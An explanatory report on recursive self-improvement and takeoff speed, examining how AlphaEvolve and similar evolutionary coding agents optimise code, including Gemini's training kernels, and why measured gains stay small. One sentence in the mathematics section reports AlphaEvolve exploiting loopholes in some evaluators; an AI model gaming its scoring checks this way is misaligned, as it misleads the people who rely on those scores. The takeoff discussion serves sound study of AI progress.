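# Recursive self-improvement through AI-driven code optimisation, and whether a fast takeoff is desirable

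## What is recursive self-improvement, and why does code optimisation matter to it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. The idea goes back to the late 1950s, but it has become a practical matter because companies now use AI to write and speed up the software they use to make new AI. A well-known example is AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps the best versions and changes them again. Google has applied AlphaEvolve to open problems in mathematics and to the code that trains Google's own language models.

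According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Fridman suggested to Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in July 2025 that AlphaEvolve potentially enables "something like recursive self-improvement" in programming. He wondered whether a later system with the full range of human intellectual ability might be a simple program that improves itself. Hassabis thought this possible but was "not sure it's even desirable because that's a kind of hard takeoff scenario". He said current systems were hybrids, with a human in the loop making various decisions. He saw no reason why a system could not eventually do the whole job end to end, but said the systems of 2025 were not good enough. They did well with a very specific task, such as speeding up matrix multiplication, but making a better version of themselves was too unconstrained a request.

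Two months earlier, in an on-stage interview at Google's developer conference, Kantrowitz had asked Hassabis more bluntly whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis replied. He described AlphaEvolve as an interesting first experiment and agreed that discovering a self-improvement loop was one way progress might accelerate. As a precedent, he cited AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and taught itself chess and Go in under 24 hours. But a board game has exact rules and a clear winner, and he considered it an open question whether anything similar would work in the much messier real world.

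This report uses two distinctions that people often confuse with each other. The first is about who does the work. In a hybrid pipeline, such as the one AlphaEvolve works in, AI does part of the work while people set goals, write tests, check results or decide what to deploy. In end-to-end self-improvement, an AI system does every step of making its successor, including choosing what to try.

The other distinction concerns speed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard or fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a soft or slow one lasts years or longer. Self-improvement is one possible cause of takeoff, but there are others. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists recursive improvement as one of four routes beyond human-level AI, along with more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm,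 and large collectives of AI agents. A self-improvement loop could also run slowly. Fridman suggested that a long sequence of small improvements might slow down as it went on. Hassabis agreed that purely incremental progress would look like that, and thought much depended on whether an AI could make a leap as large as the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models.

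### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Most later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that, because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

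The early steps of the argument are close to true by definition, since a machine that is better than everyone at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines than the people who designed it. The argument can fail at the word "unquestionably", because a first improvement does not guarantee a long run of them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some other input.

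How far machines can improve through self-improvement depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself. Ability then doubles about every seven generations, for as long as the pattern holds. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first, however many generations follow.

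The origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Good did not use, is uncertain, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it from 2001. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky reserved it for improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on some task. An AI that makes a company's AI systems faster does not necessarily meet that condition.

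### What counts as self-improvement

Some of AlphaEvolve's results improve programs or mathematical constructions that have no bearing on AI, so they don't help build the next language model. For example, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch one central sphere in 11-dimensional space. The previous record was 592.

Other results improve part of the process that produces AI. AlphaEvolve uses language models from Google's Gemini family to propose code changes. It found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in the code that trains Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as faster training for the model that underpins the system.

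For self-improvement to be recursive, each improvement has to raise the ability to improve further, and faster training code does not obviously do so. Finishing training 1 per cent sooner does not make a Gemini model a better programmer. The saving could still help indirectly, if Google used the freed chips for a bigger training run or more experiments and got a better programmer as a result. Whether an improvement to AI's production is also recursive therefore depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

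Repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. AlphaEvolve may run for days on one program and improve it hundreds of times without changing the model that proposes the changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) makes the same point about the field as a whole. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a usable test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

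AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term for end-to-end self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, it defines this as an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "We are not there yet". Genewein and colleagues, at another company, use the term for any process in which AI contributes to AI research and development and the resulting systems then contribute more. They conclude that weak forms are arguably already at work. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has begun comes from this difference in definition, since both companies describe people as still taking part.

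The word "self" can also mislead, because it suggests one program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly rejects that as a requirement. The whole system that makes AI improves, and that system can include many AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and data centres. The process is recursive so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

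### How a large model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

Developers begin by gathering text, images and computer code, removing duplicates and low-quality material, and deciding on the mixture. Existing models now produce a growing share of this data, such as worked solutions to problems whose answers a program can check. Better code helps by filtering data faster and by generating and checking new examples, but it alone is not enough to determine which data will make a model more capable.

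Training then needs many thousands of chips working together in data centres. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international scientific assessment. Software assigns jobs to machines, and a better scheduling program leaves fewer chips idle. Engineers also write chip designs in a kind of code, so an AI that edits code can propose changes to a future chip's circuits, but this doesn't make the chip faster to manufacture.

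The training code runs two main stages. In pretraining, it gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of fragments of text. In post-training, it adjusts the weights again, using examples of good answers and tasks where success is rewarded. Most of the computing in both stages is matrix multiplication, which small programs called kernels carry out on the chips. Kernels run so many times that even a slight speed-up is useful.

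Better training code can perform the same computation in less time, as AlphaEvolve's improvement for Gemini did. This makes the model cheaper to train but leaves the finished model unchanged. Better code can also change the computation itself, through a new network design or a new rule for adjusting the weights, so that the model learns more from the same amount of computation. This second kind of change is harder to test, because nobody knows whether it works until a model has been trained with it.

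Before a company commits to a large training run, its researchers test ideas in experiments on small models, discard most of them and try the promising ones at a larger scale. Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up the machines and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Faster code makes each experiment cheaper, and a coding agent can write and run many more of them, but that does not mean the agent can judge which ones are worth running.

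Finally, developers evaluate the model with tests that include mathematics problems, programming tasks and checks for dangerous behaviour. They use the scores to judge whether a change helped and whether the model is fit to release. Code speeds up this stage too, but speed is of little use if a test measures the wrong thing, because every later decision then rests on a misleading score.

### Effective compute

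Chips and code both affect how capable a model a company can train. Researchers often combine them in one measure, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a laboratory with 10,000 chips finds a method that reaches the same result with half the computation, it has the effective compute of 20,000 chips running the old method.

Genewein and colleagues break recent growth in effective compute into three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar has increased by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase per year. The algorithmic factor is uncertain, and they also cite an estimate of about 6 for recent models.

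A separate estimate, used as a rough check, gives growth of the same order. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, an average of about 2.5 times a year. GPT-2 is a very modest target, so this rate need not hold for the most capable models.

Training code can be improved in two ways. A better learning method reduces the number of operations needed to train a model. A faster kernel doesn't change that number but gets more operations per second out of the same chips. Both raise effective compute without new chips, and they can do so quickly. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. New chip factories and power stations, by contrast, take years to build.

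Google co-founder Sergey Brin, on stage with Hassabis in May 2025, guessed that algorithmic advances would matter even more than advances in computing power. He cited simulations of bodies moving under gravity, where better algorithms had contributed more than faster machines.

Genewein and colleagues report that most past gains in AI's algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes rather than from breakthroughs like the transformer. This matters for a system like AlphaEvolve, which Hassabis judged good at small steps but unproven at large ones. It is harder to say how far software alone could keep increasing algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power, so the past decade's record does not show what better code would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing.

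## How does a system such as AlphaEvolve improve code?

AlphaEvolve improves code by trial and error. According to Google DeepMind, people define what counts as better and AlphaEvolve works out how to achieve it. Many of the language model's suggestions are wrong or useless, but they do little harm because an automatic test filters them out and later attempts build on the suggestions that scored well.

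### The loop, step by step

The user first writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. For a mathematical problem, the evaluator can be very simple. To find the largest network of points and lines with a certain property, for example, it runs the candidate to get a network, checks that the network has the property and returns the network's size. For other problems, the evaluator may have to train and test a machine-learning model.

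The user also supplies a seed program, which must run but can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. Special comments mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest of the code stays fixed and connects those blocks to the evaluator.

AlphaEvolve keeps the seed and its later versions in a database, along with their scores. In each round it picks one program as the parent, which is the program to change, and a few others to show the model as inspiration. It does not always pick the highest scorer, because the best program so far may be a dead end while a weaker one contains a useful idea. Google DeepMind says that the database draws on two older methods for keeping a varied stock of programs:

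- MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. A short program then competes only with other short programs, so a long one with a slightly better score cannot push it out.
- An island model splits the programs into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. If one group settles on a poor approach, the others can still find a better one.

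Next, AlphaEvolve assembles a prompt, the text it sends to the language model. The prompt contains the parent's code, the other chosen programs with their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. Users can add explanations, equations or entire research papers. They can also write several versions of a passage for AlphaEvolve to choose from at random, which makes the model's answers more varied. In one illustration from Google DeepMind, the task is to improve a program that classifies images. The prompt includes an earlier version with an average score of 0.513 and the current one with 0.624, so the model can use the differences that came with a better score.

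The 2025 AlphaEvolve system used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced most of the suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones.

The model usually outputs a diff, a list of exact passages to replace and the new code for each. In the image example, the diff increased the number of processing blocks in the network from three to six and switched to a training rule that keeps the weights small. AlphaEvolve applies the diff to the parent to produce a new program, the child. For very short programs, the user can have the model rewrite the whole program instead.

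The evaluator then tests the child in stages, starting with small, quick tests. Only children that do well move on to harder ones. This saves time, because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, which AlphaEvolve spreads over many machines. If the user wants a quality that is hard to write a test for, such as simplicity, a separate call to a language model can grade it.

The evaluator can return several scores, and Google DeepMind found that this often helped even when only one score mattered. The company suggests this is because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, which gives the model more varied examples.

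AlphaEvolve adds promising children to the database, where they can become parents. It runs many of these rounds at the same time and is designed to test as many ideas as possible rather than to finish any one of them quickly.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve its prompts. In an extra step, the model suggests instructions and context for future prompts, which AlphaEvolve stores in a second database and improves alongside the programs. This lets AlphaEvolve change part of its own method during a run, but the model's weights and the evaluator stay the same.

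In outline, the main loop is:

```
database = seed program and its scores
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent, others = pick programs from database
    prompt = instructions + others with scores + parent
    edit   = answer from the fast model (or, less often, the strong one)
    child  = parent with the edit applied
    scores = results of the tests, easiest first, stopping at a failure
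    if child looks promising: add child and scores to database
return the best program in database
```

### A small example

One of AlphaEvolve's real tasks was to choose tile sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. A chip cannot hold two large matrices in its fastest memory at once, so the kernel cuts the multiplication into blocks called tiles. Large tiles let the chip reuse each number more often once it is loaded. But a tile that is too large does not fit in the memory, and a tile wider than the matrix wastes part of the work on empty space. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, so engineers need a rule that picks a tile size for any shape.

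The following example greatly simplifies that task, and all its scores are invented. The evaluator times each rule on two multiplications, one producing a large square matrix and the other a narrow matrix 96 columns wide. The seed rule, A, always uses 64-by-64 tiles, and its speed counts as 100 on both.

| Round | Rule | Parent | Change | Large square | Narrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
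| 0 | A | none | 64 × 64 tiles for everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | B | A | 256 × 256 tiles for everything | 150 | 60 | 105 |
| 1 | C | A | 32 × 32 tiles for everything | 70 | 110 | 90 |
| 1 | D | A | 4096 × 4096 tiles for everything | fails | not run | none |
| 2 | E | B | 32 × 32 tiles if the result is narrow, otherwise 256 × 256 | 150 | 110 | 130 |
| 3 | F | E | 320 × 320 tiles in place of 256 × 256 | 144 | 110 | 127 |
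| 3 | G | E | tiles 256 high and 96 wide if the result is narrow | 150 | 140 | 145 |

In the first round, D runs out of memory on the first test, so the evaluator does not run the second. C has a lower average than the seed, but suppose the database also keeps the best rule for each shape. C then survives because it is the fastest on the narrow matrix. In the second round, the model receives B as the parent and C as inspiration, and combines them into E, a rule that checks the shape first. If AlphaEvolve had discarded C for its low average, the model would not have had it as inspiration. In the third round, the fast model only adjusts a number, which makes the rule slightly worse, while the strong model proposes non-square tiles.

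The real task used many more shapes, which Google DeepMind collected from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve optimised its rule on half of them, and the team used the other half to check that the rule also worked on new shapes. A bad rule could slow the kernel down but could not make its answers wrong, because tile sizes only affect how the kernel divides up the work.

### What each part contributes

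Google DeepMind tested which parts of the system matter by removing them one at a time, an experiment known as an ablation. The two test tasks were finding faster ways to multiply matrices and arranging spheres around a central sphere.

The most basic test removed evolution by giving the model the seed program every time, so it never saw its earlier results. This checks whether AlphaEvolve does better than asking a model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. A second test left out the background information about the problem. Of three further tests on the matrix task, one switched off the evolution of prompts, another allowed changes to only one function instead of the whole file, and the third used only a small model.

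Removing any of the tested parts made the results worse. Google DeepMind published the results as curves averaged over three runs. They are good evidence that each part helped on these tasks, but little evidence of how much it would help on others.

The test with the small model matters most for recursive self-improvement because it led Google DeepMind to find that AlphaEvolve's results improve as the underlying language model does. A better Gemini model therefore improves AlphaEvolve without any other change to the system, and AlphaEvolve has already helped make Gemini cheaper to train.

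Two of Google DeepMind's earlier systems, AlphaTensor (2022) and AlphaDev (2023), used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and did not rely on a general-purpose language model to suggest code. AlphaTensor found ways of multiplying matrices, and AlphaDev found faster sorting routines in a processor's low-level instructions. A third, FunSearch (2023), combined a language model with evolution, and found new solutions to a problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. But it evolved only a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed millions of suggestions from the model, and did not benefit from using a larger model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions.

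### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The usual method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. His method also works when the entries are themselves matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using the method once on the blocks and again within each block multiplication takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

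Using fewer multiplications at this small size also speeds up the multiplication of large matrices. If a 4 × 4 method needs *r* multiplications, a computer can apply it to blocks of larger matrices, then to blocks within those blocks, and so on. Making the matrices four times as wide multiplies the work by about *r*, so multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n* to the power log<sub>4</sub> *r* operations. That exponent is about 2.807 for 49 multiplications and 2.792 for 48.

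AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard optimisation routine. The evaluator ran each search program from many random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers in each method to whole or half numbers to make sure the method was exact. The successful search program emerged after 15 rounds of changes, which included adding random noise and a penalty for numbers far from whole or half values. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes in this way, but for 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the existing record of 23 multiplications.

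Google DeepMind described this as the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. The words "in this setting" matter because a method that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 can also multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, as *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out. But Winograd's method assumes that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but generally false of matrices, so it cannot be applied to blocks and the saving does not carry over to larger matrices. AlphaTensor had found a method with 47 multiplications that does work on blocks, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

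AlphaEvolve's version needed complex numbers even when the matrices contained only ordinary ones, which makes each multiplication take more computation. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) soon found an equivalent method that uses only fractions, described in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They also note an earlier announcement of a similar result, but say in later work that this earlier result could not be rewritten without complex numbers.

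Their first version of the 48-multiplication method needed 315 additions and other minor operations. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 204 in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*. The best 49-multiplication version needs 156. Using the new method on a matrix cut into blocks therefore saves one block multiplication but requires 48 more block additions. Multiplying two blocks of width *m* in the ordinary way takes about 2*m*<sup>3</sup> operations and adding them takes *m*<sup>2</sup>, so the new method uses fewer operations overall once the blocks are wider than about 24. This counts only arithmetic, and on real chips moving data can take longer.

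Nobody has found a 47-multiplication method for complex numbers. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists this as an unsolved problem and describes 48 as unlikely to be the minimum. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, part of an online catalogue of such methods, still gave 48 as the lowest known number in November 2026.

AI has also made progress on a related question, which is how fast the number of arithmetic operations grows for extremely large matrices. An exponent describes this growth, and the lowest known in 2022 was about 2.373, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. An OpenAI model's method then lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, as Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page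 paper arguing that no method can achieve a lower exponent, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A computer has checked part of the proof. Neither result settles the 4 × 4 question, since a 47-multiplication method would give an exponent of about 2.777, well above 2.25.

AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method is separate from its contribution to training Gemini, though both involve matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve sped up the training by finding better tile sizes, which leave the mathematics of the multiplication unchanged.

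### Why and when the method works

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. The paper also reports the cases in which AlphaEvolve fell short.

Evolving programs instead of the mathematical objects themselves may help because many of the best objects are regular, and a short program can describe a regular object of any size. Searching among short programs therefore avoids a huge number of irregular objects that are good but not the best.

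The other reason is that asking a language model for a suggestion is far slower than making a small change to an object and checking it, so an ordinary search can test many more candidates in the same time. AlphaEvolve therefore evolves search programs, as it did for matrix multiplication. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far, and may test millions of candidates. The programs that succeed early in a run tend to make large, rough improvements, while later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

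The score should measure how close an attempt is to a solution. One of the 67 problems is to arrange cylinders so that every cylinder touches every other. If the evaluator only counted touching pairs, cylinders that almost touched would score no better than cylinders that were far apart. When the researchers based the score on the distances between the cylinders, the search was faster and more successful. They also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in some evaluators.

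Expert advice made a large difference. In one experiment, the researchers asked AlphaEvolve for the smallest possible set of points with a certain property in a grid of *q*<sup>2</sup> points, where *q* is a square number. Without hints, it found sets only about *q* log *q* points smaller than the full grid. The researchers then told it that a reduction of about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible, which is far greater when *q* is large. They did not explain how to achieve this, but AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets and eventually reached the full reduction. The researchers usually set up a problem in no more than a few hours, but they were experienced users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months refining their descriptions of a problem.

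A stronger model was not always the better choice. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but it cost about 15 times less per unit of input text and 30 times less per unit of output. It beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. Mixing in some suggestions from a cheap model sometimes gave better results than using only the strong one, possibly because they added variety.

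Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had the time to work out. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Hassabis has a similar view of such systems. Small steps can still add up, as they have in making AI algorithms more efficient.

### Why the gains level off

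An evolutionary agent's score can rise because it has found a new idea or only better settings for an old one, and the score alone doesn't show which. To find out, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 complete runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). The runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming, used five language models and lasted 100 rounds each.

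In a typical run, the score jumped suddenly and then stayed flat. On the mathematics tasks, the best program was usually only about six successive changes away from the seed. Most of the computation went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

The most common edit was adjusting a number. Edits that brought in an outside software library were much more likely to raise the score, and edits that changed the program's structure or made it run more efficiently were also more likely to, but all three kinds were much rarer. The model also added lines identical to ones it had deleted earlier in the same chain of programs. These made up about 30 per cent of the added lines in the median run, and their share rose as the run went on in 118 of the 121 runs.

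Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the late progress a much simpler method could achieve. They took programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure and tuned the numbers in them with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations per program. For 13 of 15 programs, this matched or beat the best score from the whole evolutionary run. In one geometry task, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of the run gave 0.886. In these runs, the language model mainly contributed the program's structure, and ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later evolution.

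Another experiment suggests that breakthroughs depend more on the examples accumulated in the prompt than on a single lucky answer. The researchers took 36 programs that had each set a new best score in a run, and sent the prompt behind each one to a model ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but they typically reached about three quarters of its score.

These findings may not apply fully to AlphaEvolve, which was not one of the four systems studied. It uses thousands of suggestions, while the study's runs had 100 rounds, and its search for matrix multiplication methods took 15 successive changes, more than twice the length of the study's typical chain. A longer run might get past a plateau that stops a short one. But the repetition grew worse over time and appeared in all four systems and with all five models, so extra rounds alone may be an inefficient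 way to make progress.

Two of the systems in the study, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, are open versions of the same idea. OpenEvolve keeps an archive in the style of MAP-Elites and often serves as a baseline. To use fewer suggestions, ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which language model to send each request to. A third open system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), uses islands. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, and with equal budgets it beat both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. Anyone who can write an evaluator and pay for a language model can therefore use the basic method, but not everyone has access to the most capable models or the largest computing budgets.

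Developers have tried to get past the plateaus by giving the search new information. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) introduced DeepEvolve, a system that looks up outside research during the run instead of relying only on what the language model already knows. Google DeepMind has suggested changing the model itself. It sees a natural next step in training the next generation of Gemini on AlphaEvolve's results, since the improved model would probably also improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

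## How much has AI-optimised code sped up the making of AI?

Google has so far reported only small savings in training its own models. AlphaEvolve's best-documented contribution cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Coding agents have made some programs run several times or even hundreds of times faster, but many of those programs do only a small share of the total work or were slow to begin with.

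### AlphaEvolve's results inside Google

The 1 per cent came from the rule for choosing tile sizes. Google DeepMind found that the new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than its experts' rule did. AlphaEvolve needed days for work that would take engineers several months, according to the technical paper, or weeks, according to the company's announcement.

AlphaEvolve also improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have room, and that room goes to waste because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores each machine for a given job. If the job would take a share *c* of the machine's free processing capacity and a share *m* of its free memory, the score is

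−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of space. The sum of the last two is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula also favours machines where the job uses up both resources at the same rate. Google DeepMind evolved the formula in a simulator built from past workloads, tested it on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not been given, and then deployed it everywhere. It recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average. That figure covers the whole company, which uses its data centres for much besides AI.

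A third result concerns FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, the step in which a transformer relates each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had generated and already optimised, which engineers don't normally change by hand. Google DeepMind reports a speed-up of up to 32.5 per cent for the kernel and of 15 per cent for the code that prepares its inputs and outputs. The change was for one configuration of a model already in use, so it made the finished model cheaper to run but did not shorten any training.

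AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, and Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software that later turns designs into physical layouts found the same saving independently, so the chip would probably have had it without AlphaEvolve.

By May 2026, Google DeepMind was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard when a chip's fast memory is full. Similar work had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind does not say how much these changes sped up its chips or its training. The largest training speed-ups it reports come from customers. Schrödinger, a computational chemistry company, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and to run.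 The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Google DeepMind does not say how well either company had optimised its code beforehand, so these results are hard to compare with the 1 per cent for Gemini.

### Why a 23 per cent faster kernel saves only 1 per cent

Speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part used to take. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967.

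Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share *p* of that time goes on one part. If that part becomes *s* times as fast, its time falls from *p* to *p*/*s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, so the new total is

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

and the time saved is *p*(1 − 1/*s*). However large *s* becomes, the saving can never exceed *p*.

For the Gemini kernel, *s* is 1.23 and the saving is 0.01, so *p* is 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), which means the kernel took about 5.3 per cent of training time before the change. (If "23 per cent faster" means that it took 23 per cent less time, the share was about 4.3 per cent.) Matrix multiplication as a whole takes up far more of the training time, but AlphaEvolve tuned only one of the kernels involved.

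Doubling the kernel's original speed would have saved 2.7 per cent of training time, and an infinitely fast kernel would have saved 5.3 per cent. Each repeat of the same improvement also saves less, because a faster kernel takes up a smaller share of training time. A second 23 per cent speed-up would save about 0.8 per cent.

Large savings therefore have to come from many different parts of the process. If each improvement cuts the remaining training time by 1 per cent, halving the training time takes 69 of them, since 0.99<sup>69</sup> is about 0.5. Genewein and colleagues estimate that AI's algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year. Matching that rate would take about 109 such improvements a year, so each one would provide about three days of progress at that rate.

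The law limits the overall speedup much less when one part takes most of the time. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Google researchers sped up a method of computing on encrypted data. One step took 9.4 of the 10 milliseconds that a central operation needed. AlphaEvolve cut that step to 3.5 milliseconds and the whole operation to about 4, so the operation sped up nearly as much as the step did. The search took less than 24 hours.

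### Kernel results from 2026

AI-written kernels improved quickly in 2026, but the reported speed-ups vary widely because researchers use different baselines. The largest come from comparisons with plain code. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite three operations used in large language models. The new versions ran 93, 181 and 1,101 times as fast as the reference versions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They were also clearly faster than FlashInfer, a library of optimised kernels. That comparison is a better test because a company that cares about speed would already be using something like FlashInfer. The agents processed about 1.9 billion tokens, or fragments of text, to produce these results.

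The gain is much smaller against the best existing code. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent that wrote FlashAttention kernels for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Across a range of realistic cases, its kernels were on average 1.10 times as fast as the fastest kernel available for each case on Hopper, and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell. On Blackwell, the agent's kernel was faster in only 63 of 124 cases. Still, FlashAttention is among the most heavily optimised programs in AI, so any average gain over the best alternatives is a strong result.

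Compilers, which translate code into chip instructions automatically, are easier to beat. *JAXBench* (2026) measured speed-ups over Google's XLA compiler on TPUs. On five of its kernels, asking Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly and keeping the best answer gave an average speed-up of 1.07 times, and four of the five had no correct answer within 144 attempts. Letting the model revise its earlier attempts raised the average to 2.43 times, and adding more background information raised it to 3.82 times. Building on earlier attempts also made a large difference in Google DeepMind's tests of AlphaEvolve.

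Less selective tests show smaller speed-ups. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 46.6 per cent of the correct AI-written kernels were slower than ordinary PyTorch, and the median speed-up was almost exactly 1. The share of slower kernels ranged from 18 per cent on one Nvidia chip to 76 per cent on another, so a company may have to repeat the search for faster kernels whenever it changes hardware. This is less of a problem if the search is quick. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speeding up the company's production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cutting development time from weeks to hours.

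None of these figures shows how much faster a complete model runs. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this by putting kernels from five agents into working models and comparing them with the kernels that companies use. Speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times for whole models. Only 20 per cent of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Amdahl's law explains part of the shrinkage, but combining the kernels also caused failures. 37 per cent of the winning kernels for whole layers broke when they ran on top of the same agent's lower-level kernels.

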